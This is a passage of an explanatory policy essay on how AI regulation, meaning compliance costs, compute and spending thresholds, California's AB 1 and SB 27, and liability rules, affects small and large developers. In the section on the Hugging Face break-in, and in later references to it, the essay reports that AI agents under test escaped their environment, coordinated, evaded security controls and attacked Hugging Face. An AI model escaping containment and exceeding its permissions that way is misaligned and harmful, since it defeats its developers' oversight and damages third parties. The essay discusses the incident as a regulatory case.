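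The disputed figures are still cited. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats both the €400,000 and the 17 percent. Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who runs the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, uses the €31 billion figure in her headline, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

### Newer surveys and estimates

Few people have measured what firms spend on compliance. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), seven of the 15 people surveyed reported spending less than 10 hours a month on the AI Act and the GDPR together. This is weak evidence of a light burden, because the sample is small and most of the organisations were still at an early stage of preparing. They may spend far more time once the high-risk duties apply.

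*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), written by Hacker, Kilian and Costas for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, reports that makers of high-risk systems said they had particular trouble getting the information they needed for compliance when they built on open-source models. According to reframe Tech, one of the foundation's projects, the paper drew on fifteen interviews and a workshop, and was supported by the German AI Association, which represents AI companies. These accounts call for some caution because the association's members would benefit from lighter rules.

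Small developers can be as short of time as they are of money. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that an organisation needs 6 to 12 months to put a single technical standard into practice, and European standards bodies were planning about 35 for the AI Act. Small firms and individual developers often lack the legal expertise to work out which rules apply to them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) describes online tools meant to help them do this cheaply.

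The Commission's later figures suggest that its initial cost estimate was too low. In November 2025 it proposed extending simpler documentation and other relief to mid-sized firms, which it expected to save at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). That is nearly half of the highest total it forecast for the entire Act in 2021. The market has grown since then and the two estimates may count different things, but a saving that large is hard to reconcile with a total cost of €100 million.

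### Do heavy rules protect large firms?

If a fixed cost keeps new firms out, established firms face less competition. They pay the cost too, but they may gain more from having fewer rivals than they lose, while their customers have fewer products to choose from and probably pay more. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that this can happen because compliance has fixed costs or because firms win special treatment from regulators. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* reviews the evidence on the GDPR and finds signs of damage to start-up activity and a more concentrated market.

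a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* makes this case for AI. The venture capital firm a16z, also known as Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. One of its partners, Guido Appenzeller, describes companies of seven people, most of them with doctorates in computer science and none with any legal background. Writing an impact report would slow such a company down substantially, he says, while Meta or Google can "hire an army of lawyers". He also points out that most of today's largest American technology companies were start-ups 20 years ago or didn't exist. The app study strengthens this point. If nobody can predict which small entrants will succeed, a rule that discourages many of them will probably discourage some of the future competitors of Google and Meta.

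But Appenzeller's start-ups are small only in staff. He says a few doctoral students can now raise more than $100 million, and a $500,000 audit would take at most half a percent of that. The delay might still hurt them, especially if a rival abroad doesn't need an audit. A university group with $2 million is in a very different position, and if a law exempted both as "small developers", the reasons for exempting them would be quite different.

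Large investors have a stake in arguments about small developers. a16z would prefer thresholds based on revenue, which would spare well-funded companies that haven't sold much yet. It would also prefer laws that regulate harmful uses. This doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for figures on what compliance costs its companies, and Appenzeller gives none.

A second reply is that studies of the GDPR measure the costs of privacy law much better than its benefits. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend, and they say their calculation can miss privacy gains that users don't notice or value. Johnson's review also reports some objective improvements in privacy. We can't tell from these studies whether the benefits justify a 32 percent loss to consumers.

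The Commission argued in 2021 that small firms can do large harm, because software spreads so easily that a small company can affect millions of people. It therefore expected small makers of high-risk systems to bear similar costs to large ones. It added that small firms have more to gain from public trust in AI, because they can't rely on a famous brand. The sexual image models on Civitai and Hugging Face support the point about reach, but they don't show that an audit would have helped. Someone who publishes such a model anonymously is unlikely to commission an audit, so the developers who obey the law would bear the cost.

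Exempting model developers can also shift work onto other small firms. The Future Society noted that start-ups and small businesses were among those who objected to leaving general-purpose models out of the Act during the EU's negotiations in 2023. A 20-person company that builds a high-risk product has to document how the product works. If the maker of the underlying model has no duty to explain the model, the company must work that out for itself. The interviews by Hacker, Kilian and Costas suggest that this already happens with open-source models. The documentation exemption that saves the Swiss universities money may therefore raise their users' costs.

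### From privacy law to AI

The GDPR is a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect. Faced with a complicated law and large fines, some developers withdrew products or did not launch them. A small AI developer under a heavy uniform rule would face much the same choice.

An audit law of similar cost would probably affect commercial AI companies less than the fall in new apps suggests. The GDPR raised costs, but it also cut revenue by limiting the use of personal data for advertising. In the German survey, 38 percent of developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. An audit of an AI model costs its developer money but doesn't usually stop the developer from selling the model.

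Apps are also much cheaper to make than models. A few hundred euros in legal fees can stop a hobby project, but not a training run that costs millions. Fine-tuned models are more like apps, since people make them in enormous numbers, often for very little money, and can't easily tell which will be useful. If a uniform rule treated each of them as a new model, the app market would be a fairly good comparison.

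The American frontier AI laws don't apply to small developers, and the EU requires little of those that publish open models, so the GDPR studies are weak evidence against either set of laws. The studies are more relevant to proposals to extend audits or similar duties to every model.

The app studies may understate the effect on developers who give their models away. An app company that stays in the market can recover some of its compliance costs from its customers, but a university that publishes a free model has no customers to charge. The university can also avoid the whole cost by not releasing the weights.

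## Where should the line be drawn, and what should it measure?

In the second half of 2026, American legislators argued over where duties for frontier AI developers should start. In California, New York and Illinois, these duties start at 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Several new proposals would lower that to 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A lower threshold covers more developers, but the burden on them depends on what else the law measures. California's newest bills also measure a developer's research spending.

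### From Anthropic's draft to California's new bills

Anthropic proposed the lower threshold in June, arguing that some highly capable models now take less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had written. The draft classed models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

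David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on 17 October that some of the draft bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Safety advocates, by contrast, objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the text, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

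Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed line, and said the costs would fall on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. His ratio is about right, since the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times the line. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through a system of government approval.

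California was meanwhile moving towards stricter rules. On 18 November its governor, Gavin Newsom, released a report by state agencies and outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Taken literally, "all AI companies" means that a seven-person start-up would have to meet the same baseline as OpenAI.

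The two main bills that followed on 7 December are narrower. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, and SB 27 would slow down the largest laboratories.

| Law or bill | Model line | Developer line | Main duties at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developers | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, risk summaries |
| AB 1, all frontier developers | 10^25 FLOP | None | Some duties, apparently including risk assessment and incident reports |
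| AB 1, large developers | 10^25 FLOP | More than $100 million a year on frontier research and development | State-assigned evaluators inside the company |
| SB 27 | 10^25 FLOP | More than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development | Cap on the share of computing used for research, and a delay before new models can assist it |

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan writes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that AB 1 reserves its strongest requirements for companies with the resources to meet them. In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) went through both bills clause by clause, endorsed them and noted that their meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories. Legislators can take up the bills when they return in January, and they also have a proposal for an outright moratorium, SB 11.

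Congress could override much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have published the Great American AI Act, which would block, for three years after enactment, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It is still a discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), and the new Congress doesn't begin until 3 January.

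### Would 10^25 sweep in start-ups?

A rough estimate of training costs helps to test Sacks's objection. Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second and suppose that training achieves 40 percent of that speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP then takes

10^25 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds

or about 6.9 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $14 million. A model at 10^26 would cost about $140 million. These figures leave out staff and failed experiments, but they suggest that a start-up with $50 million from investors could cross the lower line and couldn't cross the higher one.

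Sacks is right that 10^25 is within reach of companies that aren't giants. His "eventually" is also fair, because a fixed amount of computing gets cheaper as chips improve. But "most of Silicon Valley" goes much too far. In June 2025, Epoch AI counted only 12 developers with a publicly disclosed model at or above 10^25. That number must have grown, but most AI start-ups build on models that someone else trained, and SB 53 covers only developers who do the large training run themselves.

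AB 1's spending test addresses much of the remaining problem. The start-up with the $14 million training run would probably spend well under $100 million a year on frontier research, so it wouldn't have to host evaluators in its offices. Unlike a compute threshold, a spending threshold doesn't become easier to cross as chips get cheaper. The start-up would still have the duties that AB 1 places on every frontier developer, and their cost would depend partly on how thorough a risk assessment has to be. A federal law could use the same kind of spending test at a compute threshold of 10^25 operations.

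The test is stricter on rich start-ups. Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP before it has much revenue has only the light duties. That training run alone costs about $280 million by the estimate above, so AB 1 would treat the company as large if it spent the money within a year. That seems a sensible change if the developer line is meant to spare those who can't afford to comply.

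AB 1 places its most intrusive duty on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and spares their small competitors, which weakens the charge that a lower threshold protects established laboratories. Mowshowitz expected critics to call the bills regulatory capture, in which firms use regulation to keep out rivals, but thought the bills would put those three companies at a disadvantage. The charge is stronger against a bill that uses only a 10^25 threshold.

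### What the Hugging Face break-in shows about the threshold

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The lawyer Goli Mahdavi told Newsweek that hundreds of them coordinated and got around security controls. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is more cautious, calling it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year met the threshold.

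SB 53 sets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP for models and separately defines the incidents that developers must report. Under that definition, losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A break-in that exposed data but hurt nobody would not count, even if the model behind it had taken 10^28 FLOP to train. If the agents ran on a model below 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold would also have put the attack outside the law, and lowering it would have removed only this second obstacle.

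AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 and require companies to report loss-of-control incidents like last summer's within 24 hours. The reporting requirement is the change that matters for a case like Hugging Face. The bill would also lower the bar for a "catastrophic risk" from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). That change might cause more problems than the lower compute threshold. Many ordinary products could conceivably contribute to one serious injury, so much would depend on the rest of the definition.

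Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also wants the law to cover more companies, and the break-in may well have helped his case politically. But OpenAI is one of the world's largest developers, so legislators can't learn much from the episode about whether smaller ones need watching.

### Should the line rise or fall?

Anthropic and Sacks disagree partly because they want the threshold to do different jobs. If it is supposed to mark a fixed level of ability, it has to fall as training methods improve:

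T(t) = T₀ / r^t

where T₀ is the original threshold, t is the number of years since and r is the yearly improvement in methods. If it is supposed to single out the leading models, it has to rise with the compute they use:

T(t) = T₀ × g^t

where g is the yearly growth in that compute. Take a threefold improvement in methods, the lowest rate assumed earlier, and the fourfold growth that Heim and Koessler reported up to 2024. After two years, a line that began at 10^26 should have fallen to 1.1 × 10^25 by the first formula and risen to 1.6 × 10^27 by the second. Anthropic's proposal is close to the first figure. Sacks's complaint that 10^25 is far from the frontier follows the logic of the second.

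Whether a compute threshold such as 10^26 operations should fall or rise over time depends on how quickly defences improve. A model that can find serious flaws in hospital software can still do harm after a better model appears, which argues for lowering the threshold. But once hospitals have used newer models to repair those flaws, the older one adds little risk, and the threshold could rise without much harm. Defences against AI-generated sexual images have hardly kept up, and raising or lowering a compute threshold in this range would not help. Leaving 10^26 in a statute for years makes sense only if the effects of better AI methods and better defences happen to cancel out.

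Legislators can let an agency adjust the threshold later instead of settling it in advance. California has considered this twice. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state division update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the threshold, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. Under SB 53 as enacted, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

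The case for delegation is that legislators have to act before they know much. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench ineffective policies and delay can leave people exposed to serious harm. A badly chosen threshold does less damage if an official can correct it within months. But delegation also creates uncertainty for developers. If a start-up planned a training run to stay below the threshold, the threshold could move before the run finished. Small developers might also reasonably fear that an agency would extend its own reach without a vote.

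A statute could instead define the line as a share of the largest known training run, say a tenth. The threshold would then track the frontier without leaving updates to anyone's discretion. But one company that trained an enormous model would raise the threshold for all its rivals, releasing some of them from duties even though their own models hadn't changed. This approach also requires reliable compute figures, which many developers don't publish.

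### Five models under nine rules

These rules are easier to compare on particular cases. The five below are invented:

- A university trains a general text model with 3 billion parameters, using 4 × 10^22 FLOP.
- A start-up with 20 staff fine-tunes an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters into a hiring tool. Its own training takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP.
- A research institute with a budget of $20 million a year trains a biology model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP.
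- A laboratory that earns $5 billion a year and spends $3 billion on frontier research trains an efficient general model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP.
- The same laboratory trains its largest model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the first two models couldn't contribute to a catastrophe and the last three might, a perfect rule would require examining the last three and exempt the first two. The hiring tool could still discriminate, but that is a separate problem.

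| What triggers the duty | University | Start-up | Biology | Efficient | Largest | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Burdens the university and the start-up |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No | No | Yes | Misses the biology and efficient models |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Misses the biology model |
| Developer spends over $100 million a year on frontier research | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Misses the biology model |
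| Developer earns over $500 million a year | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Misses the biology model |
| Tested dangerous capability | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, but only if all five are tested |
| Above a tenth of the largest run, now about 9.4 × 10^25 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Misses the biology and efficient models |
| Listed uses, such as hiring | No | Yes | No | No | No | Misses all three risky models |
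| Compute filter at 10^25, or 10^23 for biology, then tests | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

The last rule does well here because the example suits it. Suppose the start-up had instead stripped the safeguards from a capable open model and published the result. Its own training would still take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, and only the uniform rule and universal capability testing would catch it. Both would also require examining the university, and an anonymous publisher would probably ignore either one.

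Several rows have the same errors because rich laboratories tend to train large models. The rules would give different results for a start-up with no revenue and a very large model, or for a wealthy company that trains only small ones. Most American frontier laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers that meet both a compute test and a money test. This protects harmless developers better than either test alone, but it also misses a larger number of dangerous models, because a developer that fails either test is exempt. A law that required only one of the two would cover more of the dangerous models but also more harmless developers.

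### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for entity-based rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. (Ball now works at OpenAI, according to Ziosi.) They propose that a frontier AI law should apply to companies with certain features, such as very high spending on AI research and development, and cover how those companies manage risk across all their activities. The regulator wouldn't need to decide whether each new version of a model crosses a threshold.

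This approach suits the way frontier laboratories work. They change their models constantly, and much of the danger may arise before a product exists. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested inside OpenAI, so rules that apply only after release would have come too late. The risk of someone stealing the weights also depends more on the company's security than on any single model. And a company can meet such duties once instead of repeating the paperwork for a dozen variants, which matters because much of the cost of compliance is fixed.

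The main weakness of an entity-based rule is that it can miss a small developer with a dangerous model. The institute in the example spends $20 million a year and would fall below any spending threshold designed for frontier laboratories. So would a modest company that distilled a large model's cyberattack skills into a small one. Such a rule is therefore more likely to work if dangerous abilities appear first at a few rich companies and society can use the time before they spread, but it does little about the spread itself.

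Spending is also hard to measure. A company that sells cloud services, phones and AI has to decide how much of an engineer's pay counts as frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Analyzing SB 27* that SB 27 counts computing and staff pay, but only for work on models above 10^25 FLOP. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but worry that companies could cheaply avoid its limits by exploiting that definition. They also think frontier companies might benefit from research that start-ups do with their models, since that research wouldn't count towards the cap.

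Revenue is much easier to check because accountants already audit it. The venture capital firm a16z favours a revenue threshold, which tracks ability to pay reasonably well once a company has customers. But a laboratory can raise billions, train a leading model and hire hundreds of people before it sells much, and a16z invests in companies at that stage. A threshold based on research spending presumably appeals to legislators, and not to investors, because it would cover these companies sooner.

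### Measuring what a model can do, or what people do with it

A capability threshold tracks the danger much more closely. The law might name an ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help, and place duties on any model that passes a test of it. This rule would cover both the biology model and the efficient one, and it wouldn't go out of date when training methods improved. It also wouldn't penalise a large, harmless model.

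If a rule applies only to models with dangerous capabilities, someone has to test for those capabilities without knowing in advance which models need testing. The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would cost about €100,000. That is a small expense for a frontier laboratory but a serious one for a university whose model would almost certainly pass. Requiring only a short, cheap test would help, but developers would still need to know which test to use and whose results the regulator would accept.

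Tests can also understate what a model can do. A developer who hopes for a low score has little reason to search for the prompts, tools or extra thinking time that would raise it, and users may find them within weeks of release. Someone can also fine-tune an open-weight model after the test. This is a reason to use independent testers, who need training and standards of their own. Newsom's order to fast-track two recently signed laws, one on organisations that assess AI systems and one creating a registry of AI auditors, should help. Independent testers will still need a while before they can handle more than a few models at a time.

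Use-based rules don't require testing models. The EU, South Korea and Colorado already apply them to hiring, where the facts that matter, such as who gets rejected and why, appear only when an employer uses the tool. These are the only rules in the table that single out the start-up, and rightly, because its tool can treat people unfairly whatever its size. A developer who publishes a model without a particular use in mind has few obligations under them.

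Use-based rules work badly for catastrophic risks, because criminals don't report what they use a model for. The Hugging Face case is even harder for such rules to cover, since nobody had assigned the agents to attack the site. Use-based rules work best alongside a rule on frontier models, as in the EU, because each covers harms that the other misses.

### Compute as a filter, followed by tests

Heim and Koessler's proposal uses compute to select models for testing and bases most duties on the results. For the laboratory's efficient model, crossing 10^25 FLOP would trigger a notification and a round of tests. If the tests showed nothing worrying, the heavier duties would not apply. If they showed that the model could carry out a cyberattack, the laboratory would have to add safeguards before release.

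This gives the regulator a reason to choose a low compute line, since the developer of a harmless model that crosses it faces a test instead of permanent duties. It also makes Sacks's 100-fold gap less important. A model that used a hundredth of the leaders' compute can still deserve a week's examination, as long as the developer's obligations can end there. AB 1 doesn't seem to work this way for large developers, who would have evaluators because of how much they spend, not because a test found a problem.

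A single threshold would miss the biology model, even though it is 20 times over the separate threshold for such models in President Biden's order. A legislature could set separate thresholds for other fields too, but it would have to know which fields to worry about. It would also have to define what counts as a biology model, since a developer could mix biological sequences with enough ordinary text to argue that the general threshold applies.

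Models below the threshold go unexamined unless the regulator can single them out. The European Commission can do this by designating a smaller model as having systemic risk, but how well this works depends on officials learning about the model in time. If the weights are open, people may have copied the model thousands of times before an official reads the first report about it.

### Why developers gather just below a threshold

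Any fixed line gives those slightly above it a reason to move below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at the threshold.

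In their explanation, better-managed firms normally grow larger. A firm that would naturally have 52 employees can avoid the cost of the duties by staying at 49, and it loses little output. A firm that would have 200 would lose far too much output by staying at 49, so it grows and pays for the duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used the distribution of firm sizes on both sides of the line to estimate that the laws cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP in their main estimate, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained.

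The bulge may overstate how many firms stayed small. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues argued in 2022 that many firms under-report their headcount, since the bulge is much weaker in payroll records than in the figures firms declare to the tax authorities. Under-reporting is just as relevant to AI as staying small, because outsiders rarely see the true compute figures. The GDP estimates don't apply to AI, because they depend on the French labour market and on laws that affect a large part of the economy.

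For an AI developer, the same choice can be written down simply. Let B(C) be the value of a model trained with C FLOP, after paying for the training, and let F be the cost of the duties above a threshold T. A developer who would otherwise choose C will cut back to T when

B(C) − B(T) < F

A developer whose planned training run is just over the threshold loses very little by shrinking it. Under the 2020 scaling law, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 10^25 raises the model's loss by only about 0.9 percent, and better data might make up the difference. The cut also saves nearly $3 million in computing, by the cost estimate above. Cutting from 3 × 10^26 to 10^25 would raise the loss by about 19 percent, which no laboratory competing at the frontier is likely to accept. Heim and Koessler's point that developers can't easily evade a compute threshold therefore holds for the largest models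 but not for those close to the line.

Better training methods also make a size threshold less effective for the largest developers. Lifland and colleagues think progress is probably already fast enough for a newly trained model below 10^25 to beat the older, larger models that SB 27's waiting period would allow for research. A laboratory could then get around the waiting period by keeping its big models for customers and automating its research with small ones. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below 10^25. A size exemption would normally protect universities, but SB 27 applies only to developers spending more than $1 billion a year, so removing the exemption would not subject universities to the rule.

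There is little sign so far that companies are keeping models below 10^26 to avoid the state laws. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were below that threshold, but the company has been asking for a lower one.

Legislators can give companies less reason to stay just below a threshold by adding duties in smaller steps, so that no single step adds a large burden. They can also count closely related models together and average spending over several years, which makes it harder to avoid a threshold by splitting a project or delaying a payment. AB 1 and SB 27 would together create steps at 10^25 FLOP, $100 million and $1 billion. The last step looks much the steepest, because a cap on research computing could burden a laboratory more than any amount of paperwork. A company with $1.1 billion of frontier research spending would have good reason to get its reported figure below $1 billion.

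## How can liability deter useful AI work?

A developer can avoid a compute threshold by training a smaller model, but can still be sued if that model causes harm. The economic purpose of liability is to make whoever creates a risk bear its cost, so that developers don't keep the gains from a release while others pay for the accidents. But liability can discourage a useful release if the developer would pay for the harm and collect little of the benefit. It can also fail to discourage a reckless release if the harm would be larger than the developer could ever pay for.

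### Care and activity

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two main liability rules using drivers and pedestrians. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care never has to pay, which gives him good reason to take it. But careful drivers still hit people occasionally, and because they don't pay for that harm, they may drive too much. Under strict liability, a driver pays for every accident, so he has reason to choose both the right amount of care and the right number of miles.

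Liability reduces business activity by raising prices. Under strict liability, taxi firms add the expected cost of accidents to their fares, so people take fewer taxis. The maker of a free model can't pass on the expected cost of harm in this way because it doesn't charge users.

This argument for strict liability depends on simplifying assumptions that Shavell states: courts cost nothing to use and judge care correctly, and victims can do little to protect themselves. He proved that no rule based on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives when victims can also reduce the risk, as a company can by repairing its software. His analysis also counts the benefits people get from their own activities. That suits a driver, who gets most of the benefit of a trip, better than a university that gives a model away.

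American courts mostly reserve strict liability for unusual and dangerous activities. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Shavell argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that courts are wrong to confine it to uncommon activities. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main rule in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that negligence is for now the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

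### An open model that never comes out

Suppose a small developer could publish an open-weight model that would earn it $200,000, perhaps in consulting fees, and be worth $5 million to the people who used it for free. There is a 10 percent chance that the model will contribute to an accident costing $5 million, so the expected harm is $500,000. Testing that costs $50,000 would reduce the chance to 6 percent and the expected harm to $300,000. If courts make no mistakes, the results are:

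| | Release without testing | Release with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to society as a whole | $4.7 million | $4.85 million |
| Developer's profit under strict liability | –$300,000 | –$150,000 |
| Developer's profit under negligence | –$300,000 | $150,000 |

Society does best if the developer tests the model and releases it. Under negligence, the developer does so because testing frees it from liability. Under strict liability, it would lose money by releasing the model, whether or not it tested it first. It therefore doesn't release the model, and society loses $4.85 million. This is over-deterrence, the loss of activity whose benefits exceed its harms. The developer would break even if it could collect 3 percent of what the model is worth to others.

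Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay all the costs of an activity when they receive only some of its benefits. He thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market in this way. Strict liability can also change what a model does after release. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about medicine doses has good reason to make its model refuse questions about doses, even though most people who ask them need the answer for ordinary reasons.

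Shavell and Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. In the example, a payment of a little over $150,000 would make it worthwhile for the developer to release the model, but only if the payment depended on the release. A grant already spent on training wouldn't change that later decision. Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could target subsidies well enough. A general subsidy would help the developer financially, but the developer would still have the same reason to make the model refuse the question about doses.

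### When courts make mistakes

Negligence works in the example because the court recognises adequate care. Let e be the chance that, after an accident, a court wrongly decides that the developer was careless. The profit from testing and releasing the model is then

$200,000 – $50,000 – e × $300,000

which is negative when e is above 0.5. A court that was wrong more than half the time would be a very bad one, but legal costs make much smaller errors matter. If each accident led to a lawsuit that cost $1 million to defend, a 6 percent chance of one would add $60,000 to the expected cost, and the developer would give up once e passed 0.3. At $2.5 million a lawsuit, it would expect no profit even if it were certain to win every case.

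Vague standards also affect how careful developers are. "Reasonable care" may mean little to a developer until a court applies it. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled the effect in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. Let x be the amount of risk a defendant takes, B(x) its own benefit, L(x) the expected harm to others and F(x) the chance that a court finds x excessive. The defendant chooses x to maximise

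B(x) – F(x) × L(x)

At x*, the best level for society, a little more risk changes this by

[1 – F(x*)] × L′(x*) – F′(x*) × L(x*)

where the dashes mark rates of change. The positive part is there because the defendant may escape liability, which encourages it to take too much risk. The negative part is there because each extra bit of risk makes it likelier that the defendant will have to pay for the whole harm, which encourages too much caution. Either can be larger.

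Suppose courts would wrongly blame the open model's developer 40 percent of the time, leaving an expected profit of $30,000 before legal costs. Removing most of the model's medical knowledge would cost another $40,000 and reduce the expected harm by only $10,000. But if the removal also halved the chance of blame, expected profit would rise to $52,000. The developer would spend $40,000 to prevent $10,000 of expected harm, and users would lose a source of medical help.

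Now suppose that victims can rarely prove their case, so a careless developer pays damages only 10 percent of the time and a careful one 5 percent. The developer makes $150,000 by skipping the tests and $135,000 by doing them, so it skips them.

Calfee and Craswell show that courts could remove the incentive for excessive caution by awarding damages only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. A developer wrongly blamed for leaving the medical knowledge in would then face $10,000 of expected damages instead of about $300,000. But when carelessness only raises the probability of an accident, courts sometimes make a negligent defendant pay for all the harm. The smaller award would also fail to remove the incentive to take too little care.

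Published standards can make the law more predictable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have some force in American negligence cases, because courts consider what is reasonable, not just what is common. A small developer that followed a recognised standard would have a better defence, though a court could still decide that it should have done more.

### What strangers do with a model

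Much of the expected harm from an open model may come from people the developer doesn't know. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a company's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks it may be proper to hold the university liable, but not the company, unless the company had some reason to expect carelessness.

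He also imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and steal from it. Under a general strict liability rule, the model's developer would have to compensate the victim. Courts have been much more reluctant to impose such liability, even for familiar products. American car dealers, for instance, generally have no duty to check that their customers have driving licences.

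The developer of a narrow-purpose model can at least study how it might fail, but a general-purpose model has too many possible uses and modifications for its developer or an insurer to list. Courts have had similar worries about insurance when people sued the makers of non-defective components over faults in the finished product.

Over-deterrence is probably a greater danger in some parts of the AI industry than in others. Arnold and Bernardo would worry more about innovation where many start-ups are bringing AI into fields with frequent lawsuits, such as healthcare, than about frontier models, which a few large companies develop with steady investment.

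### Harm larger than a developer can pay for

Suppose a frontier developer has $100 billion in assets and a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability under strict liability is 0.1 percent of $100 billion, or $100 million, which is a tenth of the expected harm.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines this. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one. Such people take up dangerous activities too often and then take too little care. The frontier developer might release a model whose expected harm far exceeds its benefit to everyone, as long as its own profit is above $100 million.

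Negligence can give a developer a stronger reason to take precautions than strict liability does. Suppose a developer faces $100 million of expected liability, and a precaution costing $80 million would halve the chance of disaster, preventing $500 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would refuse the precaution because it would save them only $50 million. Under negligence, they would take it because it would remove the whole $100 million of liability. But if due care cost $300 million, the developer would find it cheaper to be negligent, even if the precaution removed the danger entirely.

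Ramakrishnan makes the same point with a company choosing between two releases. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the company, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might help persuade a jury that the company had acted reasonably. He adds that a company's lawyers could use this argument to win internal support for safety measures.

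### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, thinks strict liability can handle disasters if courts also change how they award damages. His 2024 article responds to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which gave liability a smaller role, mainly filling gaps until governments regulate frontier AI.

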